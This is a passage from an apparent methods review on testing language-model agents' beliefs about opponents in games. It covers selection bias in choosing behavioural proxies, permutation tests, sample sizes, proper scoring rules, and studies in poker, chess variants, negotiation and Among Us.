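An analyst can still recover some of what naming the proxies in advance would have shown. The obvious choices for four of the traits are the raise rate for aggressiveness, the bluff attempt rate for bluff frequency, the aggression factor for calling-station tendency and the showdown rate for showdown propensity. With six models, that makes 24 correlations. The published results include 12 of them, because in those cases the obvious proxy also happened to be the strongest: four for aggressiveness, three for bluff frequency and five for calling-station tendency. All 12 have the expected sign, with strengths from 0.6 to 0.9.

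The other twelve are no stronger than the proxy reported in their place, but could be any amount weaker. For example, Gemini's scores for aggressiveness might have a correlation of 0.8 with the raise rate, or of zero. Risk tolerance has no obvious proxy, so no similar comparison is possible for it.

### The same error in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this error in 2009. Functional MRI tracks activity in tens of thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Many researchers had looked for voxels whose activity was related to people's personality or emotions. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that the published correlations were often too high to be believed. Noise in both kinds of measurement should have kept them below about 0.74, even if the underlying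 relation were perfect.

Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 such articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of the 53, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, selected the voxels with strong correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. When Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with ten people and 10,000 voxels, it produced very high correlations and convincing graphs.

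They also compared temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that fitted best had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures, but that is no basis for trading. TriEx has far fewer candidate proxies, but it also has only five players, and a small sample makes a chance match with any one proxy more likely.

Selection can also create false differences between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy by Takahashi and others, in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the exact location because it fitted the men's data, which inflated the men's correlation but not the women's. An analyst would inflate DeepSeek's correlation in the same way by choosing the proxy that best fitted DeepSeek's scores and then using it to compare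 DeepSeek with Gemini.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call the practice "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They found that 42% of the 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one case. They didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the affected analysis and the distortion could be small.

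One of their demonstrations shows why the analysis is worth redoing properly. They tried to work out from brain activity what kind of object people were looking at and which task they were doing. With double dipping, they seemed to identify both with over 90% accuracy, but they got equally good results from random numbers. When they used separate data to select voxels, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, 50%. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object stayed at about 75%. A corrected analysis of TriEx might similarly keep the result for aggressiveness and lose some of the others.

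*Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) points out that the error is a form of selection bias. It is neither new nor specific to brain scans.

### Ways to avoid it

The simplest remedy is to name one proxy and its expected sign for each trait before play, as in the protocol described earlier. The analyst then tests only one correlation per trait, so its ordinary exact p-value is valid. However, the analyst may name a poor proxy and miss a real relation. The analyst can still report other proxies if they are labelled as exploratory.

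Publishing the full table of correlations takes almost no extra work, whatever the analyst chose in advance. For TriEx, the table would contain 240 correlations, from eight statistics for each of thirty combinations of model and trait. If all the models were guessing, we would expect about 20 of the 240 to be 0.9 or stronger, and about 4 to be perfect. Overlap between the statistics doesn't change these expected numbers, but it makes the actual count vary more. The published correlations, which are only the strongest ones, show that at least 14 of the 240 are 0.9 or stronger. If the full count were 80, chance would be a poor explanation, but if it were 18, there would be no reason to look for another one.

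The full table would also show whether the strongest proxy scored much higher than the rest. If raise rate scores 0.9 and every other statistic scores below 0.4, that suggests the agent was judging raises in particular. If six statistics all score 0.8 or 0.9, it is meaningless to say which one the agent "used".

An analyst who doesn't know which proxy is right can choose one using some opponents and test it on others. Vul and colleagues recommend a version of this for brain scans, in which researchers select voxels using half of the scanning runs and measure the correlation in the other half. Here, the analyst has to split the players rather than the hands of the same five programs. A fixed-strategy player folds at nearly the same rate in both halves of its hands, so a chance match between five scores and five fold rates would reappear in the second half.

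With twenty programs, for example, the analyst could use ten to find the best proxy and its sign, then compute a single correlation on the other ten. Selecting the proxy doesn't inflate that correlation, so this method is especially useful for estimating how strong the match is. The drawback is that the smaller sample requires a stronger correlation. With ten programs, rho has to reach about 0.56 to be significant in a one-sided test, compared with about 0.38 with twenty.

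### Testing the strongest correlation

If splitting the players would leave too few, the analyst can keep them all and estimate how strong the best correlation would be by chance. The usual quick method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of proxies. With five players and four or more proxies, no correlation can be significant at the 0.05 level after this correction. Even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 0.017, which becomes 0.067 when multiplied by four.

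A max-statistic permutation test is more precise because it takes the overlap between proxies into account. It compares the strongest observed correlation with the strongest ones that appear when the agent's scores are shuffled among the players. Brainder credits the statisticians Westfall and Young, who published their book on such methods in 1993. The steps are:

1. Put each player's statistics in one row, and the agent's score for that player beside it.
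2. Compute the correlation between the scores and every statistic, and write down the strongest, ignoring its sign.
3. Shuffle the scores among the players, leaving each row of statistics intact.
4. Compute all the correlations again, and keep only the strongest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible shuffle, or for about 10,000 random ones if there are too many.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose strongest correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. With random shuffles, count the original arrangement as one of them.

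Keeping the rows intact preserves the overlap. A player who raises a lot and folds little still does both after the shuffle, which breaks only the link between the player and the agent's opinion. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* applies the same principle by permuting whole brain images. As Brainder notes, the statistics don't have to be independent when the distribution comes from permutations. The test does assume that, if the agent knew nothing, any player could equally well have received any score. If the players sat at several tables, the analyst should shuffle only within tables.

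This table shows the test on the invented rates. The agent ranks the players, from most to least aggressive, as maniac, loose-aggressive, loose-passive, tight-aggressive and tight-passive. The first row shows the correlations for these scores, and the other rows show the correlations for three of the possible shuffles.

| Scores | Entry rate | Raise rate | Bluff attempt rate | Showdown rate | Strongest, ignoring sign |
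|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent gave them | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Shuffle A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Shuffle B | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shuffle C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

An analyst who reported only the strongest proxy would give a perfect correlation with the entry rate and a p-value of 0.017. But eight of the 120 possible arrangements have a perfect correlation, positive or negative, with one of the four statistics, so the correct p-value is 8/120, or 0.067. If the analyst had fixed a positive sign for every statistic in advance, only four arrangements would count, and the p-value would be 0.033.

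The same shuffles give a corrected p-value for every proxy. In the notation of *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures*, the corrected p-value for proxy i is

Pr(max |T| ≥ |tᵢ|),

where tᵢ is the observed correlation for that proxy and max |T| is the strongest correlation after a shuffle. The raise rate has a correlation of 0.9 in the example, and 32 of the 120 arrangements have a strongest correlation of at least 0.9, so its corrected p-value is 0.27. The Bonferroni correction would give 0.33. *PERMUTOOLS*, which describes a software package for such tests, recommends the max-statistic method because it is less likely to miss real effects. For the perfect correlation, though, both methods give 0.067, because five players have too few possible orders for any correction to do better.

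For each of the two perfect correlations in TriEx, the corrected p-value is 16/120, or 0.13, if the eight statistics rank the five programs in eight distinct orders. It would fall to 0.05 only if the statistics produced three or fewer distinct orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. A claim about the best of all thirty results would need a further correction for the other 29.

Wang and colleagues could also test all thirty results together. They would shuffle the five programs' statistics in the same way for all six models, find the thirty strongest correlations again, and average them. If only one or two of the 120 shuffles reached the observed average of 0.81, the results as a whole would be good evidence that the profiles match behaviour. The test would be better if they first fixed the expected sign of each correlation. This is probably the most informative test that the existing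 data allow.

### Combining proxies instead of choosing

A composite proxy averages the players' ranks on several statistics, so the analyst does not have to choose one. In the invented example, the average of the four ranks puts the players in exactly the agent's order. If the analyst decided to average before seeing the results, there is only one comparison, so the p-value of 0.017 is valid and the result is significant. The strongest single correlation was not significant after accounting for all four statistics.

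However, this composite includes the entry rate and the showdown rate, so it measures general activity more than aggressiveness. A composite for aggressiveness should include only measures of raising, because adding irrelevant proxies will usually weaken the correlation.

When several analyses are equally defensible, the analyst can run them all and report the results together, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. For example, an analyst might measure aggressiveness with three statistics, each calculated with or without the first ten hands and with or without checks, which gives twelve correlations. The conclusion doesn't depend much on these choices if the correlations range from 0.6 to 0.9, but it does if they range from −0.2 to 0.9, in which case the analyst should not present 0.9 as the main result.

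Twelve such correlations all use the same players and scores, so they are not independent confirmations. To test them together, the analyst can average them and shuffle the scores as before. In the invented example, the four correlations average 0.8. Only two of the 120 arrangements, the agent's own order and its reverse, have an average that far from zero, so the p-value is again 0.017.

This approach works only if every analysis on the list is a reasonable measure of the trait. Showdown propensity is expected to correlate negatively with fold rate, so DeepSeek's correlation of 0.8 would count against agreement here.

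### How many opponents are enough?

Most of these problems become manageable with more opponents. To estimate how many, an analyst has to decide how strong a relation the test should be able to detect and how often. By a standard approximation, the number of players needed to detect a true rank correlation of ρ is

n ≈ 3 + 1.06 × ((a + b) / artanh ρ)²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a depends on the significance threshold and b on the chance of detecting the relation. For a two-sided test at 0.05, a is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detection, b is 0.84. A Bonferroni correction for eight proxies lowers the threshold to 0.00625 and raises a to 2.73.

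| True correlation | Players needed, one proxy named in advance | Players needed, correcting for eight proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |

A true correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable target, because an agent with that much insight would have a useful but imperfect picture of its opponents. Detecting it takes about 31 players with one proxy, and about 48 when correcting for eight. A max-statistic test would need somewhat fewer than 48, depending on how much the proxies overlap. If the analyst names one proxy and its sign in advance, about 25 players are enough. The approximation is rough for the smallest numbers in the table.

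A test using the twenty graded programs suggested earlier would have about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 with one proxy, but only about 30% after correcting for eight proxies. Choosing one proxy in advance would roughly double the chance of detecting the correlation without playing more hands. It would also be easy to build fifty opponents, since they are programs, but the main expense is running the language-model agent against them all.

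Correcting for selection makes the p-value valid, but the correlation is still inflated. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) argues that small samples combined with strict corrections are the main reason for the inflated correlations in brain imaging, more so than the double dipping that Vul and colleagues blamed. When the sample is small and the threshold strict, the only correlations that pass are those that are very strong in that sample, whatever their true size.

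With five players, only a perfect correlation can be significant in a two-sided test, so any significant result will have a rho of 1, however weak the real relation. With twenty players and a Bonferroni correction for eight proxies, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant result will overstate it. An analyst who wants to know how well an agent's beliefs match its opponents' behaviour, and not only whether they match at all, should estimate the correlation on opponents that were not used to choose the proxy.

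## Testing forecasts of what the other player does next

Even a correct ranking of players by past play can be little help with an agent's next decision. An agent about to bluff needs to know how likely this opponent is to fold now, and a ranking doesn't include that probability. Past play may also mislead, for example if the opponent's record reflects a run of good cards. A stronger test is to ask the agent how likely an action is before the opponent acts, then score that probability against what the opponent does.

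To run this test in poker, the experimenter pauses the game just before an opponent's decision and asks a copy of the agent how likely the opponent is to fold, call or raise. The software stores the answer and, after the opponent acts, uses a formula to score the forecast. The experimenter repeats this over several hundred decisions.

Comparisons between agents are fairest when they all forecast the same recorded hands, because in live games one agent may face easier decisions than another. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) did this with recorded games of hide-and-seek. In its main comparisons, a missing or invalid forecast counted as the largest possible error. Without such a rule, an agent could improve its average by failing to answer the hard questions.

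### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is

(q − y)²,

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An agent that gives a raise an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the player raises and 0.64 if not. An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is −ln(q), where q is now the probability the agent gave to what happened. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the player raises and 1.61 if not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and an agent that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Analysts can avoid this by adding a tiny constant to every probability, as *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) does for forecasts of Rock, Paper, Scissors. But if a model often gives 0% to things that happen, its average score may depend heavily on the constant.

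Both scores are proper, which means that they favour honest forecasts, like the binarized scoring rule described earlier. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the agent's error. The first is due to the opponent's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it without more information.

In an invented example, a player makes 100 decisions. He raises in 30 of the 50 he makes from a late seat and in 10 of the 50 he makes from an early seat. The table compares two agents with two simple forecasters.

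| Forecaster | Chance of a raise, late seat | Chance of a raise, early seat | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Agent B | 95% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| The player's overall raise rate | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The two agents rank the situations identically. If they had to pick the more likely outcome each time, both would be right 70% of the time. But Agent B is so overconfident that it scores worse than a forecaster that always predicts 50%. A poker player who relied on Agent B would make expensive mistakes, because a bluff that makes money at a 95% chance of a fold can lose money at 60%.

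Agent A is calibrated, since events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. But calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster that always gives the player's overall raise rate is also perfectly calibrated, even though it makes the same forecast for both seats. The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and distinguishing between situations in which the player acts differently.

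With three possible actions, the usual Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three, so it runs from 0 to 2. Uniform guessing scores 0.67. Wang and Liu use this sum but treat its maximum as 1. Brier scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both studies use the same formula.

### What a forecast has to beat

A score needs something to compare it with. Four baselines are cheap to compute:

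| Baseline | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | The same probability for every legal action |
| Base rate | The opponent's share of each action over the whole record |
| Last move | The opponent repeats its previous action |
| Frequency count | The opponent's share of each action up to this point |

Uniform guessing is the easiest baseline to beat in poker, where players fold far more often than they raise. The base rate is harder to beat and slightly unfair to the agent, because it uses later hands that the agent hasn't seen. The analyst can turn the last-move rule into a probability by using the share of times the opponent has repeated its previous move so far.

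The frequency count is usually the most informative comparison, because an agent could match it just by keeping a tally. Xie and colleagues add one imaginary instance of each action so that no forecast is ever 0%. With three possible actions, if a player has raised on 4 of 10 decisions, the forecast for a raise is 5/13, or 38%. An analyst can also keep separate counts for different situations, such as facing a bet on the turn. An agent that beats the overall count but not the separate ones has learned that the situation matters, but no more about it than the separate counts show.

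The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including two simplified forms of poker. At each decision, the models gave probabilities for the opponent's hidden state, such as its card. Kingston and colleagues compared these with the probabilities a perfect reasoner would give if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, one that no other player can exploit. They measured the distance as how much probability would have to move for the two to match.

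When the models had no memory of earlier hands, their beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away on average, compared with about 0.35 for uniform guesses, so they seem to have learned something. But a forecaster that started with the correct odds and never updated them was only 0.17 to 0.23 away. The models would have done better by using those odds and ignoring the opponent's moves. However, only one of the four opponents played the equilibrium strategy, so a model that correctly read the habits of the others could have scored worse for it.

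### The best possible forecast

The ceiling is the score of the best possible predictor against this opponent. Some of the Rock, Paper, Scissors programs in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. Someone who knows the rule will still be wrong one time in ten. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the other two moves, the best forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.185 on the three-action scale and a log score of 0.39. As Wang and Liu point out, a perfect forecast gets a log score of zero only if the outcome is certain.

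An agent's score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. If uniform guessing scores 0.667 against a program (the baseline) and the best possible score is 0.185 (the ceiling), an agent that scores 0.40 has covered 55% of the distance. Against an opponent that picks each of the three moves with equal probability, the baseline and the ceiling are the same, so the experiment can't measure forecasting skill.

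The ceiling also depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose a poker program raises with the best 20% of its starting hands and folds the rest. Anyone who saw its cards could predict every move. For an opponent who can't see them, the best forecast is a 20% chance of a raise each time, which gives an average Brier score of 0.16. It would be unfair to expect an agent playing against the program to do better.

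If the opponent is a program, the experimenter may know the exact probability of its next move. The experimenter can then compare the forecast with that probability instead of the move itself. This removes luck from the score, so a perfect forecast has an error of 0. Xie and colleagues did this with a hide-and-seek game in which the hider chooses one of two places and the seeker tries to choose the same one. Some of their programs kept a simple estimate of the other player's habits, and others also modelled how the other player learned.

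They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast the programs' moves. When the prompt included the program's type and settings, training cut the average squared error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always forecasting 50%. On a new set of matches, removing the type and settings from the prompt raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had learned to forecast programs described in the prompt, but was much worse at working out from play which program it faced. Extra training with the description left out of half the examples lowered that error to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with every description included.

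GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, had a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues asked it what the program expected GPT-5.4 itself to do next. The error of its answers was 0.027, about twice that of a constant answer (0.013). In a smaller test of six matches, replacing its answer with the correct one cut the error of its forecasts of the program's next move from 0.043 to 0.015. GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief to make a forecast, but had trouble forming that belief from the history. Profiles built from a supplied summary, like those in TriEx, don't test the harder step of forming the belief.

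### The hidden piece in chess

Joshi measured both how accurate a model's beliefs were and how predictable its opponent was, using a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king is the Regent at the start. From their fourth turn, players can secretly make any of their other pieces the Regent, and they can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. A transfer doesn't use up the turn. The software logs where the Regent is throughout the game.

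On each turn, the model received the board and its own past moves. It replied with a move and a list of squares that might hold the opponent's Regent, giving a probability for each and the remainder to all the unlisted pieces. The model was forecasting a hidden state that the opponent could change, rather than the opponent's next visible move. The opponent was always the same program of moderate strength, which did not take the model's beliefs into account.

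Joshi's main results come from 80 games by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They concern captures of pieces to which the model had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. In the first batch of games, none of 22 such captures took the Regent. In the second, 1 of 40 did, which makes 1 of 62 overall. Joshi also ran smaller tests of other models:

| Model | Confident captures that took the Regent | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
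|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

Stronger models seem to do better, but the samples are too small to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result of 4 of 8 is compatible with good calibration. With a longer answer limit, Gemini 3 Flash's rate changed by almost as much as the gap between it and GPT-5 mini, though that change could also be noise.

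Across all of Flash-Lite's captures, the Brier score for the captured piece was 0.1445. Uniform guessing among the opponent's remaining pieces scored 0.0203, about a seventh as high (lower is better). Nearly all of this gap (99.3% in the first batch and 98.7% in the second) came from the confident captures. A wrong forecast of 70% scores 0.49, while a wrong uniform guess of one in twelve scores only 0.007. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh hundreds of cautious ones.

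Captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs because a model can only capture pieces that the opponent has left exposed, and those are less likely to be the Regent. Joshi therefore also scored every square that Flash-Lite named on every turn once transfers became possible. The beliefs were still worse than uniform guessing, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. An earlier analysis had found no difference because it included the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is the Regent, and these easy answers hid the later errors.

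Some beliefs are also missing. Flash-Lite gave a usable belief 86% of the time in the first 25 of its own moves but only 48% of the time in the next 25, so the results are weaker evidence about long games. With reasoning switched off, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made a legal move every time but gave a usable belief only 3.8% of the time.

The task may have been nearly impossible. Joshi separated it into predicting when the program would transfer the status and which piece would receive it. The piece was fairly predictable. Given that a transfer had happened, a predictor using only public information had the right piece among its top three 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a naive method. But the timing was close to random, and knowing the likely piece helps little without knowing when the transfer will happen. When the rules did not determine the answer, no predictor that Joshi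 tested reliably beat uniform guessing, including a hand-built tracker that could read the game's internal state (though presumably not the Regent's location).

So we can't conclude that Flash-Lite missed something a better player would have seen, only that it was badly overconfident. If twelve pieces remain and nothing distinguishes them, the right forecast is about 8% for each. A model can work this out by counting the pieces, even if the opponent is unpredictable. By the formula above, the expected Brier score per piece is 0.08 for that forecast and 0.46 for a forecast of 70%.

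The overconfidence may have little to do with hidden pieces. Joshi cites a separate benchmark, ConfidenceBench, in which Flash-Lite was by far the worst calibrated of 15 models, but argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas these errors were concentrated in captures. That argument isn't strong, because the Brier score would concentrate the gap in the confident forecasts for any overconfident model.

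### Preferences in a negotiation

Some studies score beliefs about an opponent's preferences, which the experimenter sets in advance. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) used negotiations over several issues at once, such as the destination and accommodation for a holiday. Each negotiator gives every issue a weight and every option a value, and a deal is worth the sum of weight times value over all the issues. A language model had to estimate one side's weights and values from that side's offers and their timing.

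Four negotiating programs played one another on five topics, in 60 sessions of up to 20 rounds. Each session gave two tasks, one for estimating each side's preferences, for a total of 120. For each task, Kuru and colleagues listed every possible deal (between 240 and 625, depending on the topic) and compared its estimated value with its true value. They used Spearman's rho to compare the estimated and true rankings of the deals, and root-mean-square error to measure the size of the errors.

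They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 against two counting methods. The Frequentist method adds weight to an issue whenever the negotiator's position on it stays the same from one offer to the next, and values an option by how often it appears. The Scientist method compares groups of offers instead of single ones. Averaging the published results over the five topics gives:

| Method | Average rho (higher is better) | Average error (lower is better) |
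|---|---|---|
| Frequentist (counting) | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Scientist (counting) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform the counting methods on most topics. But the simplest counting method has the highest average rho, so the averages give little support for this conclusion. Its lead comes from one topic with strongly opposed interests, where its rho was 0.90. On the other four topics, the best language model beat the better counting method twice and tied with it twice. This comparison favours the models because it uses the best of eight for each topic, which is the same problem as picking the best of eight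 proxies.

The two measures also rank the methods differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the smallest error but comes seventh on rho, while the Frequentist method is first on rho and seventh on error. An agent needs the right order to choose which of two deals to propose, but it also needs the sizes to judge how much the other side would give up for a concession.

The prompt included two assumptions, that early offers reflect negotiators' true ideals and that issues on which they rarely change position matter more to them. The counting methods rest on similar assumptions. The models therefore only had to apply the prompt's assumptions rather than infer how preferences show up in offers, and they did about as well as a short program.

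### The next action in a guessing game

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, scored forecasts of other players' actions. In their main game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 40. But if the others reason the same way, their average will be lower too, so winning depends on predicting how many steps of this reasoning they will take.

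After each round, their system prompts a language model to explain why the opponent made its choice. The system turns the explanation into a diagram that links what the opponent saw, through intermediate steps such as "adjusting to my last move", to what it did. To make a forecast, the model works through the diagram step by step, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct forecasts of the same opponent. The system keeps only the steps that come up most often.

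Cao and colleagues added the parts one by one. GPT-4o made the forecasts, and the opponent was another copy of GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step. They measured prediction error as a percentage deviation.

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rare steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
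| With past examples | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the simplest diagram, which only listed what might influence the opponent. The intermediate steps raised forecast accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but raised the win rate from 0.19 to 0.51. Small gains in accuracy may matter a lot in a close game, or the diagram may have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in some other way. Testing the accuracy of forecasts does not show whether agents act on them.

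The diagram and examples also helped weaker models that had not built them. Against the same opponent, Llama-3-8B's deviation fell from 76.1% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 45.8% with the diagram and examples. As with the opponent descriptions in Xie and colleagues' experiment, using an existing account of an opponent is easier than producing one.

All the comparisons are with other ways of prompting language models. A program that predicted each opponent would repeat its last number might also have done well, especially in a game where the numbers tend to stabilise. The forecasts were single numbers without probabilities, so they can't show whether the agent was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong.

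### Assigned roles in Among Us

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested beliefs about an assigned role on a much larger scale, with 21 models and 8,718 games. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, is based on the game Among Us, in which crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while one or two secret impostors kill them. The survivors hold meetings to discuss whom to eject. As in MafiaScope, the software has a record of everyone's role.

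Agents give the probability that each of the other players is an impostor, once before the discussion and again just before the vote. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. Across 1,920 games in which each model played against copies of itself, crewmates' scores ranged from 0.761 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.857 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores look high, but a crewmate who knew only the number of impostors could also score highly by giving every other player the same probability. With one impostor among four other players, that probability is 25%, which scores 0.813. The table compares the average scores in the four versions of the game with this baseline, calculated with all players alive and with one crewmate dead.

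| Players at the start | Average detection score | Baseline, nobody dead | Baseline, one crewmate dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.883 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.760 |

The models did clearly better than the baseline with one impostor, but with two they did about as well as a crewmate who had noticed nothing. The comparison is rough because the number of survivors varies between meetings, but it doesn't fit Mirakhor's conclusion that models have solved detection. It also suggests that results differed greatly between the easy games and the hard ones, which the 21 models' overall averages don't show.

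Mirakhor also checked calibration by grouping forecasts of similar size and comparing each group's average with how often those players were impostors. In 6,798 games between different models, the average gap was between 0.005 and 0.018 for every model, and Mirakhor calls the stated beliefs faithful. But a forecaster that always gave the same probability would have a gap of only about 0.022. A model can therefore be well calibrated here while knowing very little about which players are impostors, just as the forecaster in the earlier example was well calibrated by always giving the overall raise rate.

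When the models played copies of themselves, the gaps were larger (0.05 to 0.11). Mirakhor attributes this to the smaller samples, which had up to 9,000 forecasts per model. With 9,000 independent forecasts, chance alone would produce a gap below 0.02. Forecasts from the same game aren't independent, which makes chance gaps larger, but the models may also have been worse calibrated in these games.

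There is better evidence that the agents learned from the discussions. For all 21 models, crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostors after a meeting than before it, by 0.005 to 0.167. Some of this increase may be due to the software, which checks players' claims about where they were against its own records and marks false ones as lies in the other players' prompts. Comparing the models with a simple program that raises the suspicion score of anyone with such a mark would show how much the models added.

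## Does the agent act on what it believes

Researchers can test whether an agent acts on its beliefs about an opponent in two ways. The best-reply test checks whether the agent chooses the move that would give it the highest payoff if its belief were true, and it needs only a record of beliefs and moves. The intervention test changes the belief and checks whether the agent's play shifts as the new belief implies. This takes more work but gives more direct evidence.

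### Is the move the best reply?

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play small games in which both players choose A or B at the same time. This table, from one of their prompts, shows the points the agent would win.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Agent plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the agent thinks the opponent will play A with probability p, it should expect 3.7p + 9.1(1 − p) points from playing A and 8.5p + 4.2(1 − p) from playing B. The two are equal when p is about 0.505. B is the best reply when p is higher than that, and A is the best reply when p is lower.

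An agent that gives the opponent a 70% chance of playing A and then plays A itself has an expected payoff of 5.3 points, compared with 7.2 for B. At 55%, the same mistake lowers the expected payoff by only 0.4 points. Counting best replies gives both mistakes the same weight, so the expected loss is worth reporting as well.

In some games the agent's belief doesn't affect which action is best. Another of the prompts offers 4.2 or 4.4 points for A and 9.6 or 7.9 for B, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are drawn at random, half of two-action games have a dominant action like this, and an agent that never thinks about its opponent can choose correctly in all of them. The analyst should count only the games in which the best reply depends on the belief.

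The test also requires beliefs expressed as probabilities, so it doesn't work for trait scores. And if the opponent reacts to earlier moves, the reply that scores highest this round may be a bad choice over the whole game. Against tit-for-tat in a long prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more points in the current round, but it makes the other player defect in the next.

### How often people pass

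Economists ran this test on people long before anyone ran it on language models. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of people play the same two-action game for 60 rounds and state what they expected the other player to do. About 75% of their moves were best replies to their stated beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) used 14 different games with three actions each, and people gave the best reply to their stated beliefs in just over half of the games.

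Random choice would pass 50% of the time with two actions and 33% with three, so people in both experiments did clearly better than chance but far from perfectly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people think harder about the other player's incentives when they state a belief than when they choose a move. A gap between belief and action is not unique to language models. A model that passes 75% of the time in a two-action game does about as well as Nyarko and Schotter's participants.

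### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

The Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment described at the start showed a much larger gap. Llama 2 70B Chat usually predicted that its opponent would repeat the same move, yet played little better than chance. Riemer and colleagues then tried to find out where the failure arose.

The model may have failed to act on its prediction because it couldn't see the prediction when it chose. One experiment tested this by putting the prediction in the prompt. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, predicted correctly 92% of the time in this setup. If it had always played the best reply to its prediction, it would have scored 0.12 points a round below the best possible score, but it scored 0.64 below. With a similar question-and-answer prompt and no prediction, it scored 0.88 below. Adding the prediction therefore helped, but most of the gap remained.

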